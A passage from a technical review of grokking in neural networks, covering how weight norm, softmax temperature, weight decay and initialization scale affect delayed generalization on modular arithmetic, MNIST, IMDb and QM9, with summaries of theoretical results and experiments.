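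Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, tested this on modular addition by changing the temperature while holding the norm fixed. The network was an MLP with three weight matrices, trained with AdamW and cross-entropy. Holding the norm 15% above the baseline, the norm at which an unconstrained run had grokked, raised the median grokking time from 3,675 to 12,600 steps for p = 59, and from 1,775 to 6,050 for p = 97. In a three-layer homogeneous network, weights 15% larger make the scores 1.15³ = 1.52 times as large, so by the rescaling argument, a temperature of about 1.5 should compensate. This network isn't exactly homogeneous, but dividing the scores by T = 1.5 brought them within about 3% of their baseline size, and the grokking times fell to 4,700 steps for p = 59 and 2,188 for p = 97.

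Truong estimates, by interpolating to an exact match of the score size, that the temperature undoes 83% of the slowdown for p = 59 and 89% for p = 97. Some of the rest may come from the learning rate, which the experiment left unchanged. AdamW's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so if the norm is 15% larger, each step turns the weight vector less and training should take about 15% longer. At T = 1.5 the networks took 28% and 23% longer than at baseline. These results are good evidence that, with cross-entropy, the norm delays grokking in these networks mainly by enlarging the scores.

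*Unpacking Softmax* (2025) reports that networks with smaller scores at initialization learn more compressed representations and do worse on data from outside the training distribution, so smaller scores may not always be better for generalization.

With squared error, the 15% increase in the norm made grokking take 1.9 times as long for p = 59 and 1.7 times as long for p = 97. The temperature barely changed the size of the outputs at grokking, because the targets fix that size, and Truong concludes that the norm must affect grokking in some other way. But a temperature of 1.5 still removed about half of the slowdown. The rescaling argument makes this less surprising, because it applies to any loss computed from outputs divided by the temperature.

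Squared error also gives a preferred norm a more literal meaning. The outputs have to match targets of a definite size, so in a homogeneous network each direction of the weight vector has at most one norm at which it can fit the data exactly. In a two-layer network with targets of 1, for example, a direction that gives outputs of 0.01 at norm 1 fits at norm 10, and a direction that gives 0.04 at norm 1 fits at norm 5. If the directions that generalize produce larger outputs for the same norm than those that memorize, they will fit the data at smaller norms. The exact values still depend on the scale of the targets. Doubling the targets would multiply each of these norms by √2 without changing which directions generalize.

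## Theory: what small weight decay does after the training data are fitted

A network with more weights than it needs can fit its training data exactly in many ways. Under squared error, the weight settings that do so form the zero-loss set. Weight decay keeps pulling the weights toward zero after they reach this set, and several theorems describe how the weights then change.

### A model with two weights

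*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) begins with a model that has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂. The model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and its task is to add the inputs x₁ and x₂. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights with θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 fit this example, so the zero-loss set is a straight line, but only the weights (1, 1) add every pair of inputs correctly.

Musat starts the weights at (−1, 1). The training loss, (θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)², has the same gradient for both weights, so gradient descent raises them equally until they reach (0, 2). There the model fits the training example but computes 2x₂ instead of the sum. Weight decay then moves the weights slowly along the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 to (1, 1). The table shows the model's results at each stage on a new input, (3, 1), whose correct answer is 4.

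| Stage | Weights (θ₁, θ₂) | Norm | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (3, 1) | Error on (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Training example fitted | (0, 2) | 2.00 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| After slow decay | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The norm rises while the model fits its example and falls while it learns to add. It starts and ends at the same value, although the model is at its worst at the start and perfect at the end. A small norm is therefore a sign of a good model only among weights that already fit the training data.

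Decay alone would pull the weights from (0, 2) toward the origin, lowering θ₂ and leaving θ₁ at zero. But as θ₂ falls, the output for the training example drops slightly below 2, and the gradient pushes both weights up. In each step, decay lowers θ₂ by 2ηλ and the gradient soon raises each weight by ηλ. On net, θ₁ rises by ηλ and θ₂ falls by ηλ, so their sum stays constant.

Because the gradient cancels part of the decay, the norm falls more slowly than under decay alone. The waiting-time formula, which ignores the gradient, gives about 0.35/(ηλ) steps for the norm to fall from 2 to 1.41, but on the line the norm takes about 2/(ηλ) steps to get within 1% of 1.41. In Musat's runs, the training loss was very low after about 10 steps, but the test loss took a few hundred. With smaller λ, the weights stayed closer to the line and took longer to reach the end.

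### Drift along the zero-loss set

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that training has the same two stages for a broad class of losses when weight decay is very small. They study gradient flow, the continuous motion that gradient descent approaches as the learning rate goes to zero:

dθ/dt = −∇F(θ) − λθ,

where F is the training loss. Over any fixed length of time, as λ tends to zero, this path approaches the one that training would take without decay. That path ends at a point θ_fit in a set M of minima of F.

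The effect of decay appears only over times of order 1/λ. Measured in the slow time s = λt, the path approaches the solution of

dθ/ds = −P(θ)θ, starting from θ_fit,

where P(θ) projects a vector onto the directions in which M extends at θ. The norm falls fastest in the direction −θ, so −P(θ)θ is the direction in which it falls fastest without leaving M. In the two-weight model, −θ at the point (0, 2) is (0, −2), and its projection onto the line is (1, −1), which points toward (1, 1).

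The drift leads toward points where no small movement within M reduces the norm to first order, though such a point need not have the smallest norm in all of M. If the drift converges to a strict local minimum of the norm, training with small enough λ ends close to that minimum.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The loss is smooth (three times continuously differentiable, with some further regularity), so that a bounded path settles at a single point. Networks with ReLU activations are excluded because ReLU has a kink at zero.
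- Without decay, the weights stay bounded. This excludes classification tasks in which the network can separate the classes perfectly. Cross-entropy then keeps pushing the weights to grow, so there is no θ_fit from which a drift could start.
- M is a smooth surface, and the loss curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction that leaves it. The gradient then quickly returns the weights to M when decay pulls them off. The proof breaks down where the surface crosses itself or changes dimension.
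- λ tends to zero. The theorem gives no error bound for any particular λ, and it describes gradient flow, not Adam or training on random batches.

The theorem doesn't require large initial weights. Any start will do, as long as the path without decay ends on such a surface.

Boursier and colleagues illustrate the drift with matrix completion, the task of reconstructing a matrix from some of its entries. They generated a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, meaning that it can be built from three patterns of rows and columns, and revealed half of its entries. The model was a product of two smaller matrices with 400 weights between them, trained with λ = 0.001. By about time 1 it fitted the revealed entries, but its weights were large and it reconstructed the other entries poorly. From about time 100, all but three of its singular values (the strengths of its patterns) began to shrink toward zero. By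 about time 10,000 the model had recovered the original matrix.

The paper also reports the same sequence in a two-layer ReLU network with 100 hidden units, which learned a function of one variable from 10 points. The network fitted the points by about time 1 and generalized much better by about time 100,000, when its weight norm was far lower and its graph had fewer kinks. The theorem doesn't cover this network because ReLU isn't smooth, so the drift probably doesn't depend on perfect smoothness.

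Boursier and colleagues add that, as far as they know, grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports an apparent exception, an MLP trained with squared error that groks at the same step with and without weight decay.

Musat independently reaches a very similar result and shows geometrically why the loss doesn't interfere with the drift. Gradient flow never increases the sum of the training loss and the penalty λw². A network that starts in the zero-loss set with squared norm V₀ therefore keeps its training loss below λV₀, and it stays arbitrarily close to the set if λ is small enough. Musat also proves that the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to the set nearby, since the cosine of the angle between the gradient and any direction along the set is at most a constant times the distance to the set.

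The gradient balances the decay at a distance from the set proportional to λ, and the size of the gradient there is also proportional to λ. The part of the gradient that points along the set is therefore of order λ², while decay pushes along the set with a force of order λ. For small λ, decay determines the movement along the set, and the gradient only keeps the weights near the set.

The proof requires the zero-loss set to have no singular points, such as crossings. Musat shows that this holds for almost every choice of training targets. Modular addition uses targets of exactly 0 and 1, which could be an exception.

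Musat therefore tested the prediction directly by training five two-layer ReLU networks, each with 128 hidden units, on addition modulo 11, using plain gradient descent with η = 1 and λ = 0.0001. At each step, Musat estimated the nearest point of the zero-loss set by training briefly without decay, computed the direction along the set that reduces the norm fastest, and compared it with the network's actual movement over ten steps. The two directions agreed best while the test loss was falling. The test set had only seven pairs of numbers, but the comparison of directions doesn't depend on the test set.

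At any realistic λ, the training loss after memorization is small but not zero. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) calculate the remaining error for homogeneous networks trained with squared error and a decay penalty. They split the targets into patterns, each with a strength Λ that measures how easily the network can change its output in that pattern. If these strengths stay constant during fitting, the network leaves a fraction Lλ/(Λ + Lλ) of each pattern unlearned, where L is the degree of homogeneity and the loss is half the summed squared error. A two-layer network (L = 2) therefore leaves about 2% of a pattern unlearned when Λ = 100λ, and half when Λ = 2λ.

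The remaining error has the same role as the small shortfall that raised θ₁ from 0 to 1 in the two-weight model. Pracher and colleagues argue that this error keeps strengthening the patterns the task needs until the network generalizes, which takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). They also point out that linear models with fixed features can show the same timing, so the timing alone is not evidence that a network is learning new features.

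For classification with cross-entropy, weight decay stops the weights from growing indefinitely, and the training loss can level off well above zero. A network can keep learning on such a plateau. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 one-hidden-layer ReLU networks on addition modulo 31. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, every network classified all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. Their training rule takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, so plain gradient descent might move the weights much less on the same plateau.

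### From a kernel solution to a large margin

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) covers both classification and regression, but only for homogeneous networks with very large initial weights. Its argument relies on a network's output changing almost linearly when its weights change only a little. A network whose weight direction barely moves therefore behaves like a linear model with fixed features, which are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at initialization. Researchers call this the kernel regime, or lazy training. In the rich regime, the features change.

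Lyu and colleagues start from weights αθ̄, where θ̄ is a fixed vector at which the network outputs zero for every input. They show that the weights at first stay close to αe^(−λt)θ̄, so the norm decays while the direction hardly changes. Because the L-layer network is homogeneous, scaling its weights by αe^(−λt) multiplies its output by (αe^(−λt))^L. With two layers and α = 100, this multiplier starts at 10,000, so a relative change in the weights of around 0.0001 can be enough to fit the training data.

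As decay shrinks the multiplier, the direction has to change more to maintain the fit. When αe^(−λt) gets down to about 1, the required change is no longer small and the linear approximation fails. This happens at time

t ≈ (ln α)/λ,

or after (ln α)/(ηλ) steps. With α = 100, that is 4.6/(ηλ) steps.

This has the same form as the waiting-time formula of Liu and colleagues, with α in place of w₀/w_c. But the critical norm here means the norm at which the network can no longer fit its data with nearly fixed features. Good solutions need not be especially common at that norm.

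Lyu and colleagues use the margin to describe where the network goes next in classification. An example's margin is the score of its right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer, and a training set's margin is the smallest margin of any example in it. Dividing the training set's margin by w^L gives the normalized margin, which is the margin a homogeneous network would have if its weights were rescaled to norm 1.

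A network with a larger normalized margin reaches a given margin at a smaller norm, so maximizing the normalized margin is the same as minimizing the norm while keeping every training margin at 1 or more. Weight decay can therefore favor some directions of the weight vector over others even under cross-entropy, where no exact fit exists.

The classification theorem applies as α tends to infinity and λ shrinks as a power of α. For any constant c between 0 and 1, the network at time (1 − c)(ln α)/λ gives the same answers as the kernel solution with the largest margin. At some time between (ln α)/λ and (1 + c)(ln α)/λ, its weights come close to a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest normalized margin. Because c can be arbitrarily small, the transition is short compared with the time before it. For regression, the network moves from the smallest-norm fit with fixed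 features to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest weight norm among all exact fits.

These first-order conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum. Boursier and colleagues also object that the theorem shows only that the network gets close to such a point at some moment, and doesn't describe what happens later. Their own result covers the end of training, but only for regression.

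Lyu and colleagues trained a matrix model on 5% of the entries of a 97 × 97 multiplication table, with α = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. In theory, the early kernel solution reproduces the known entries and fills in zeros everywhere else, while the late solution favors low rank, which suits a multiplication table because its rank is 1. The model fitted its training entries in about 10 steps, and the test loss fell sharply after about a million. The formula gives ln 10/(ηλ), or about 230,000 steps, which is the right order of magnitude for a result that is exact only as α goes to infinity.

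They also trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, and test accuracy jumped to 100% after roughly ten times as many steps. As the theory predicts, larger α or smaller λ delayed the jump.

Under cross-entropy, however, the normalized margin can improve without the norm falling. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 proof by Lyu and Li that homogeneous networks trained without decay move toward directions that satisfy the same first-order conditions while their weights grow to infinity. Lyu, Jin and colleagues found that their modular addition network eventually generalized even without decay, though less abruptly. Weight decay may therefore speed up and sharpen a change that would happen anyway, which fits the view of Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) that grokking is a transition from lazy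 to rich training.

### When a smaller norm generalizes better

These theorems describe which solution training finds, but none shows that a solution with a smaller norm generalizes better. Boursier and colleagues call their theorem a pure optimization result, and for the effect on test loss they rely on the observation that small norms often accompany good generalization.

The two-weight model shows how much this depends on the task. Suppose the true rule were 2x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂. The training example, (1, 1) with target 2, and every step of training would be the same. But the model would have the right rule as soon as it fitted its example, with weights (0, 2), and weight decay would then slowly move it away from that rule. For the input (3, 1), its error would grow from 0 to 2 while its weight norm fell from 2 to 1.41.

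*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that a linear regression model fits its training data early, generalizes poorly for a long time afterwards, and eventually generalizes well. With m weights and only n training examples, the gradient can change the weights in at most n directions. In the other m − n directions, the weights keep their random starting values. These values add noise to every prediction on new data, and only weight decay removes them.

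With the paper's standard settings (n = 100, m = 1,000, η = 1, λ = 0.0001), the bounds imply that the training error falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, while the test error stays above 0.01 for at least about 12,000 steps. The lower bound on the time to generalize is proportional to 1/λ and grows with the logarithm of the initial scale.

Only the last part of the proof depends on a small norm. With enough training examples, linear models with small weights can't do much better on the training data than on new data. But the number of examples the proof requires grows with the fourth power of the norm of the true weights, so the guarantee is useful only if that norm is small.

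In networks with more than one layer, keeping the Euclidean norm of the weights small can favor functions that are simple in a different sense. Lyu and colleagues show this with a "diagonal" linear network, which multiplies each input xₖ by a coefficient βₖ = uₖ² − vₖ², where uₖ and vₖ are weights. For a given βₖ, the squared norm of these two weights is smallest when one of them is zero, and it then equals |βₖ|. Minimizing the weight norm therefore minimizes the sum of the absolute coefficients, the ℓ₁ norm, which favors solutions with few nonzero coefficients. The early kernel solution instead minimizes the Euclidean norm of the coefficients.

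Whether the late solution is better depends on the data. In one experiment, only 3 of 100,000 input features determined the right answer, and the network had 256 training examples. Ignoring constant factors, standard bounds guarantee generalization from about 300,000 examples for the early kernel solution but only about 100 for the late sparse one. The network memorized the training examples first and reached 100% test accuracy much later.

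In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues drew the data so that a classifier with many nonzero coefficients separated the two classes by a wide gap. The same kind of network reached 100% test accuracy early, but with further training its test accuracy dropped to nearly 50%, about chance level. They call this "misgrokking". The minimum-norm solution did worse here because the true rule wasn't sparse.

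In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) study how the choice of norm affects generalization in linear regression with far more coefficients than examples. They construct a family of norms that mix the ℓ₁ norm with the size of the largest coefficient. When the true coefficients are sparse and the data contain no noise, the minimum-norm solution fits the training data perfectly for every norm in this family. On one side of a threshold it recovers the true coefficients, but on the other its error is as large as if every coefficient were zero.

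They also measure how much an exact fit improves on a nearly exact one. The improvement is larger for norms closer to ℓ₁ and for sparser targets. With the ordinary Euclidean norm there is no improvement to first order, and if the training targets contain noise, an exact fit does worse than an approximate one. These norms apply to the coefficients of a linear model, not to the weights of a network, so the results are relevant to grokking only through what a small weight norm implies about the learned function. In the ridge regression of Xu and colleagues, the delay comes instead from the slow decay of random starting weights that the training data don't constrain.

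Mohamadi and colleagues prove that small weights reduce the amount of data needed to learn modular addition. They study two-layer networks that square the activations of their hidden units. In the kernel regime, such a network treats the numbers as interchangeable symbols, so it learns the true addition table no more easily than a version with the symbols shuffled. They prove that a kernel method with this symmetry can't reach a low squared error on the whole table unless it trains on at least a fixed fraction of it, however large the modulus p is.

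Networks with small weights need fewer training examples than kernel methods. When the task is to classify each pair (a, b), on the order of p^(5/3) examples are enough for these networks, up to logarithmic factors, while kernel methods need on the order of p². For p = 97, ignoring constants, the networks need about 2,000 of the 9,409 pairs. When the task is instead a regression that marks whether a + b equals c for each triple (a, b, c), the networks need on the order of p² examples and kernel methods need on the order of p³.

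These theorems come closest to explaining why small weights help on the original grokking task, but they leave gaps. Their norm is the size of the largest weight, chosen because AdamW tends to limit it, whereas most grokking experiments track the Euclidean norm. The lower bound for kernel methods concerns squared error, so it doesn't strictly rule out kernel methods giving correct answers. Xu and colleagues note that Mohamadi and colleagues don't prove that gradient descent finds a small-norm solution that generalizes, though their experiments suggest it does.

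Morwani and colleagues (2023) proved a related theorem about the shape of the large-margin solution. As Kumar and Sankaranarayanan summarize it, each hidden unit of a sufficiently wide network with squared activations responds to a single frequency, and together the units use all frequencies. This resembles the circles that Nanda and colleagues found in trained networks. The theorem assumes training on the entire table, so it doesn't show that a network will learn this structure from part of the table. It also measures the margin against a norm other than the Euclidean one.

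Musat tested the Euclidean norm by simulation, on addition modulo 37 with 512 hidden units and 70% of the pairs for training. At each step, Musat set the second layer to the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly, and moved the first layer in the direction that most reduced the combined squared norm of both layers. Test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, and the first layer came to arrange the numbers on circles. The training loss was zero throughout, so in this small network, reducing the norm while keeping the loss at zero was enough to produce both the delay and the generalizing solution.

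## Experiments that enlarge the initialization on images, text and molecules

The LU mechanism predicts that networks trained on data such as images and text, which normally generalize without delay, will grok if their initial weights are large enough. Liu and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, film reviews and small molecules by raising the initialization scale α.

### Handwritten digits

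The MNIST dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each showing one digit in 28 × 28 pixels. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues had already produced grokking on MNIST by training on only 1,000 images and enlarging the initial weights. They chose large weights because earlier studies had found that networks initialized this way fit data easily but generalize poorly. They counted a run as generalizing once the network classified 60% of held-out images correctly, instead of their usual 95%.

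Liu and colleagues used the same method. They drew 1,000 training images at random and trained a three-layer ReLU network with two hidden layers of 200 units and one output for each digit. They used squared error as the loss, multiplied PyTorch's default initial weights by α, and trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001 in batches of 200 images. In the runs that varied the weight decay, α was 9.

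The network fits its training images quickly, and its test accuracy improves much later. Prakash and Martin (2026) report the timing for a very similar run in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, with α = 8, half the learning rate, no weight decay and a single random seed. Training accuracy rose sharply around step 100 and levelled off between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Test accuracy rose rapidly only after about step 100,000 and peaked near step 1,000,000.

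For weight decay λ between about 0.1 and 1, Liu and colleagues found that the time to generalize was inversely proportional to λ, as in the teacher-student experiment. Stronger decay disrupted the optimization. With weaker decay, the network generalized sooner than the proportionality predicts, which they tentatively attributed to implicit regularization.

The recipe differs from ordinary practice in its initial weights, training set and loss function. The large initial weights create a gap between training error and test error. When Liu and colleagues trained on a small set of images with the weight norm held fixed, setting the norm above its standard value left training error low but increased test error.

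With a small training set, the network can fit the training data and still generalize badly. It has 199,210 weights and biases, but 1,000 images provide only 10,000 target values to match. The full training set provides 600,000, and far fewer functions can fit all of them.

Squared error makes the delay much easier to produce. After a reviewer suggested that this loss might explain the result, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with cross-entropy. To get a delay, they had to raise α to 100 and cut the training set to 200 images. Test accuracy reached 30–40% early on, stayed there for a long time and then climbed to about 75%. The late improvement started well above the 10% expected from guessing. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that the same kind of delay appeared with α = 100 and 200 images but could not be reproduced with larger training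 sets.

The size of the initial outputs suggests why the choice of loss function matters so much. If the pixel values lie between 0 and 1, PyTorch's default weights and biases give this network initial outputs of roughly 0.05. At α = 9 they are roughly 24, while the targets are 0 and 1. Under squared error, the network has to cancel these large random outputs on its training images, and this may not cancel them on other images. Cross-entropy only requires the right digit to score well above the others, so much of the initial random output can remain.

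### Film reviews and molecules

The IMDb dataset contains 50,000 film reviews, which a network has to classify as positive or negative. Liu and colleagues kept only the 1,000 most frequent words, padded each review to 500 words, and trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word. On QM9, a dataset of small molecules, they trained a graph network, which passes information between neighboring atoms, to predict how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electron cloud.

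| | MNIST | IMDb | QM9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 3-layer ReLU network, width 200 | 2-layer LSTM, 128 hidden units | 2 graph-convolution layers and a linear layer |
| Training examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Loss | squared error | cross-entropy | squared error |
| Optimizer, learning rate | AdamW, 0.001 | Adam, 0.001 | Adam, 0.001 |
| α | 9 in the decay runs | 6 | 3 |
| λ | varied | 1 | 0 |
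| Late improvement on test data | later for smaller λ | from about step 1,000 | near step 10,000 |

The effect on IMDb is weak, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The LSTM fitted the training reviews within about 100 steps and began to improve on the test reviews at around 1,000, but the improvement was gradual. The comparison run, which generalized early, started from α = 1 and also had no weight decay. Because both settings changed, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from α.

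On QM9 the comparison is cleaner, because neither run had weight decay. With α = 3 the test loss fell sharply near step 10,000, and with α = 1 there was no delay. But under the LU mechanism, late generalization can happen without weight decay only if something else shrinks the weights, so Liu and colleagues conclude that there must be implicit regularization. They infer this from the late drop in test loss, and so assume the explanation that the experiment was supposed to test.

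Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, produced a much clearer delay on IMDb. They trained a one-layer transformer on about 21,000 reviews with cross-entropy, α = 10 and λ = 0.01. Test accuracy stayed near chance (50%) until it jumped to about 87% at around step 350,000. At their learning rate of 0.001, weight decay alone would take about 230,000 steps to bring the weights from α = 10 to α = 1, so the timing is of the same order of magnitude as the norm explanation predicts. However, the weight norm fell at first, rose as the network finished memorizing, and then fell again.

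### The size of the training set

More training data can remove the delay even when the initial weights are large. On MNIST, Liu and colleagues measured the reduced training and test errors over a grid of weight norms and training-set sizes. With enough images, a network that fits its training set at a norm well above standard also classifies new images well, so weight decay has little left to improve.

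On a map of norm against training-set size, the lines of equal test error look like a thumb. The tip of each line marks the smallest training set that gives that error at any norm. As the training set shrinks toward a critical size, the time to generalize increases rapidly, similar to what Power and colleagues found for arithmetic.

When the model trains on all the IMDb reviews, the training error also rises at large norms, so the training and test errors form similar U-shaped curves. The same happens with the losses on QM9 when the training set contains many molecules. Delayed generalization requires a range of norms with low training error and high test error, which doesn't exist when the two curves nearly coincide.

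The amount of data needed to remove the delay depends on the network and the task. Zhu and colleagues trained a transformer on increasing shares of the IMDb reviews, and it still took around 400,000 steps to generalize. On Yelp's business reviews, they saw a delay with 10% of the data, about 35,000 reviews, but with larger shares the network could memorize and generalize at the same time. They also found that larger transformers needed more reviews to generalize well.

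### Later experiments with large initial weights

The MNIST experiment has become a standard test bed for research on grokking. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) describes a replication in three settings, with four random seeds each. *Grokfast* (2024) introduces a method to speed up grokking and tests it on the MNIST task with α = 8 and the QM9 task with α = 3. *Deep Grokking* (2024) extends the MNIST experiment to networks of different depths, also with α = 8 and squared error.

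Grokking on MNIST does not require weight decay. *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network* (2024) reports that a network with α = 8 groks without explicit decay. The run from the default initialization shows no delay, but it also uses plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam and a learning rate 20 times as high, so α isn't the only difference. Prakash and Martin also saw grokking without decay, but test accuracy later collapsed to about 50% when they continued training to 10 million steps. With a weight decay of λ = 0.01, it stayed near its peak for a long time, so decay helped preserve generalization.

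In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) trained the same three-layer network with squared error, α = 6 and a very small weight decay of 0.0002. Test accuracy rose late and reached only about 80%. They point out that a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, reaches nearly 98% on MNIST. That accuracy is typical for a support vector machine trained on the full dataset, so some of the gap probably comes from training the network on only 1,000 images.

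The weight decay in this run is too small to return the norm to its standard value on its own. The network made 200,000 passes through its training set, or a million steps of 200 images each. Over that time, decay alone would reduce the norm by about 18%, from 6 to 4.9 times its standard value. Either the gradient caused most of the shrinking, or the network reached its final accuracy at a norm far above the standard one.

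*Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) extends the experiment to data from physics. The Ising model describes a magnet as a grid of spins that each point up or down. The authors trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers of 48 units on spin configurations, using cross-entropy and a weight decay of 0.0005. The network grokked when its initial weights were enlarged, while the default initialization suppressed grokking.

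These experiments cover several architectures and both common losses. They make it quite certain that a large α can delay generalization on data that normally show no delay, at least when training examples are scarce, but α also changes other things besides the weight norm.

### What else α changes

Multiplying all the weights of a three-layer ReLU network without biases by 9 makes its outputs 9³ = 729 times as large. A small change in any weight then changes the outputs 81 times as much. AdamW's steps stay about the same length, so each one rotates the weight vector about a ninth as far. Any of these changes might delay generalization.

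The rescaling argument of Vysogorets and colleagues shows how to undo the effects of the enlargement while keeping the large norm. With AdamW, this requires dividing the outputs by 729, multiplying the learning rate by 9 and dividing the weight decay by 9. Apart from the effect of a tiny constant in AdamW's divisor, the enlarged network then makes the same predictions as the original at every step, so it shows a delay only if the original does. PyTorch's layers normally include biases, which must be multiplied by 9, 81 and 729 in the three layers for the match to be exact.

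A large norm therefore delays generalization in such a network only by changing the size of the outputs and the relative size of the training steps. People don't normally compensate for these effects, so the initial norm can still predict the delay well.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that the initial norm matters because it controls how fast the network learns features. Large initial weights put the network in the lazy regime, and it generalizes only after leaving that regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, had already shown that a scale factor can make essentially any model train lazily if its initial outputs are close to zero. Kumar and colleagues note that multiplying the outputs or dividing the targets by a large constant also makes training lazy,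 without enlarging the weights. They report that both methods are equivalent to large initial weights in inducing grokking.

Other experiments remove the delay without shrinking the initial weights. In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer tanh network on 1,000 MNIST images with squared error and initial weights five times the standard size. The delay disappeared when they either scaled down the inputs or rescaled the targets. In the Ising experiment, raising the softmax temperature reduced grokking, which agrees with Truong's temperature experiments on modular addition.

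*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) reports experiments that multiply a transformer's outputs by a constant s. A larger s slows grokking when the learning rate is divided by s², as Kumar and colleagues would predict, but a smaller s slows it when the learning rate stays fixed. Weight decay may explain part of the first result, because dividing the learning rate by 9 when s = 3 also makes AdamW's decay nine times slower. A test of output scale therefore also has to control the decay per step.

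It is also uncertain whether lazy training describes the MNIST runs well. Chou and colleagues regularly fitted a new linear classifier to the network's last hidden layer to see how useful its features were. This classifier's accuracy fell before test accuracy improved, so the features were getting worse instead of staying fixed. They conclude that the delay on MNIST is an artifact of the unusual training recipe. The delay and the decline in the features disappeared when they returned to standard training. But they lowered α from 6 to 1 and raised the number of images from 1,000 to 10,000 at the same time, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of large weights on the features from that of scarce data.

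The frequency study gives another explanation for the effect of a large α. With a standard initialization, networks tend to learn the smooth, low-frequency part of a function first, and low-frequency components dominate image classification. With large initial weights, networks no longer reliably learn in this order, so they can fit the training images before learning the smooth pattern that generalizes to new ones.

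## Arithmetic tasks that grok at ordinary initialization

Researchers had to multiply the initial weights by 3 or more to delay generalization on images, text and molecules. Modular addition groks with unscaled initial weights (α = 1), so unusually large initial weights can't be the whole cause of grokking on this task, where the effect is strongest.

Liu and colleagues reply that whether a start is too large depends on how the network represents its inputs. A network for modular addition keeps an embedding for each number, a short list of weights that stands for it, and the later layers (the decoder) work out the answer from the embeddings. Both start out random and change during training. Liu and colleagues argue that the critical norm is higher for a poor representation than for a good one:

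w_c(poor representation) > w_c(good representation).

An ordinary initialization scale suits a decoder whose input embeddings are random. Once the embeddings become orderly, much smaller decoder weights would be enough, so the same scale is too large.

### Counting the cases

The argument for this inequality rests on counting the inputs the decoder has to learn. In the simplified model of *Towards Understanding Grokking*, the task is ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to p − 1, and the decoder receives only the sum of the two embeddings. There are p(p + 1)/2 pairs, ignoring order. With random embeddings, practically every pair gives the decoder a different input, so it has to learn each pair separately. If the embedding of each number k is simply k, then 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 both reach the decoder as 14, and a decoder that has learned one of them also gets the other right. It then has only 2p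 − 1 inputs to learn, which for p = 10 means 19 instead of 55.

For modular addition, the good representation places the numbers on a circle at angles proportional to their values. The sum of any two positions then lies on a line through the center that depends only on the answer. With p = 113, the decoder has to distinguish 113 lines instead of 6,441 pairs.

Fewer cases plausibly require a smaller norm, though Liu and colleagues don't prove it. A decoder that gives unrelated outputs for neighboring inputs must change steeply between them, which takes large weights. Still, the norms need not differ as much as the numbers of cases. Under their assumptions about a one-layer transformer, Truong and colleagues derive that the squared norms of the memorized and rule-based solutions both grow in proportion to p, so their ratio doesn't depend on p. In their runs, this ratio was between 7.5 and 28.5.

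Nanda and colleagues' experiments with other moduli mostly fit the count. With 30% of the table for p = 53, the network had only about 840 pairs to memorize, and it never generalized at λ = 1 but grokked at λ = 5. With 30% for p = 401, it had about 48,000 pairs and generalized immediately at every λ they tried, from 0.3 to 8. Memorizing a small table seems to require so little weight norm that only strong decay favors the rule, while memorizing a very large one requires more than the rule from the start. The result for 10% of the table at p = 401 fits less well. The network never generalized, although it had about 40 training pairs per answer, compared with 34 in the p = 113 run that groks.

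### A landscape in two variables

Liu and colleagues mapped the loss over both the representation and the norm to see how the two interact. They used ordinary addition, embedding each input as a single number and giving each answer a fixed random vector of 30 entries as its target. The decoder was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 200 units each, trained with squared error. In this subsection, w is the norm of the decoder's weights alone.

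They describe the embeddings by a single number, the representation messiness m:

R = m·R_random + (1 − m)·R_linear.

At m = 1 the embeddings are random draws from a Gaussian, and at m = 0 the embedding of k is k. For each pair (w, m), a run of 10,000 steps with frozen embeddings gave the reduced training and test losses.

On the map, the training loss and its gradient are large at small norms and almost zero at large norms. At large norms, the decoder can fit its training pairs with almost any embeddings, so their messiness hardly affects the training loss, though it greatly affects the test loss. Only a slight slope in the training loss favors orderly embeddings.

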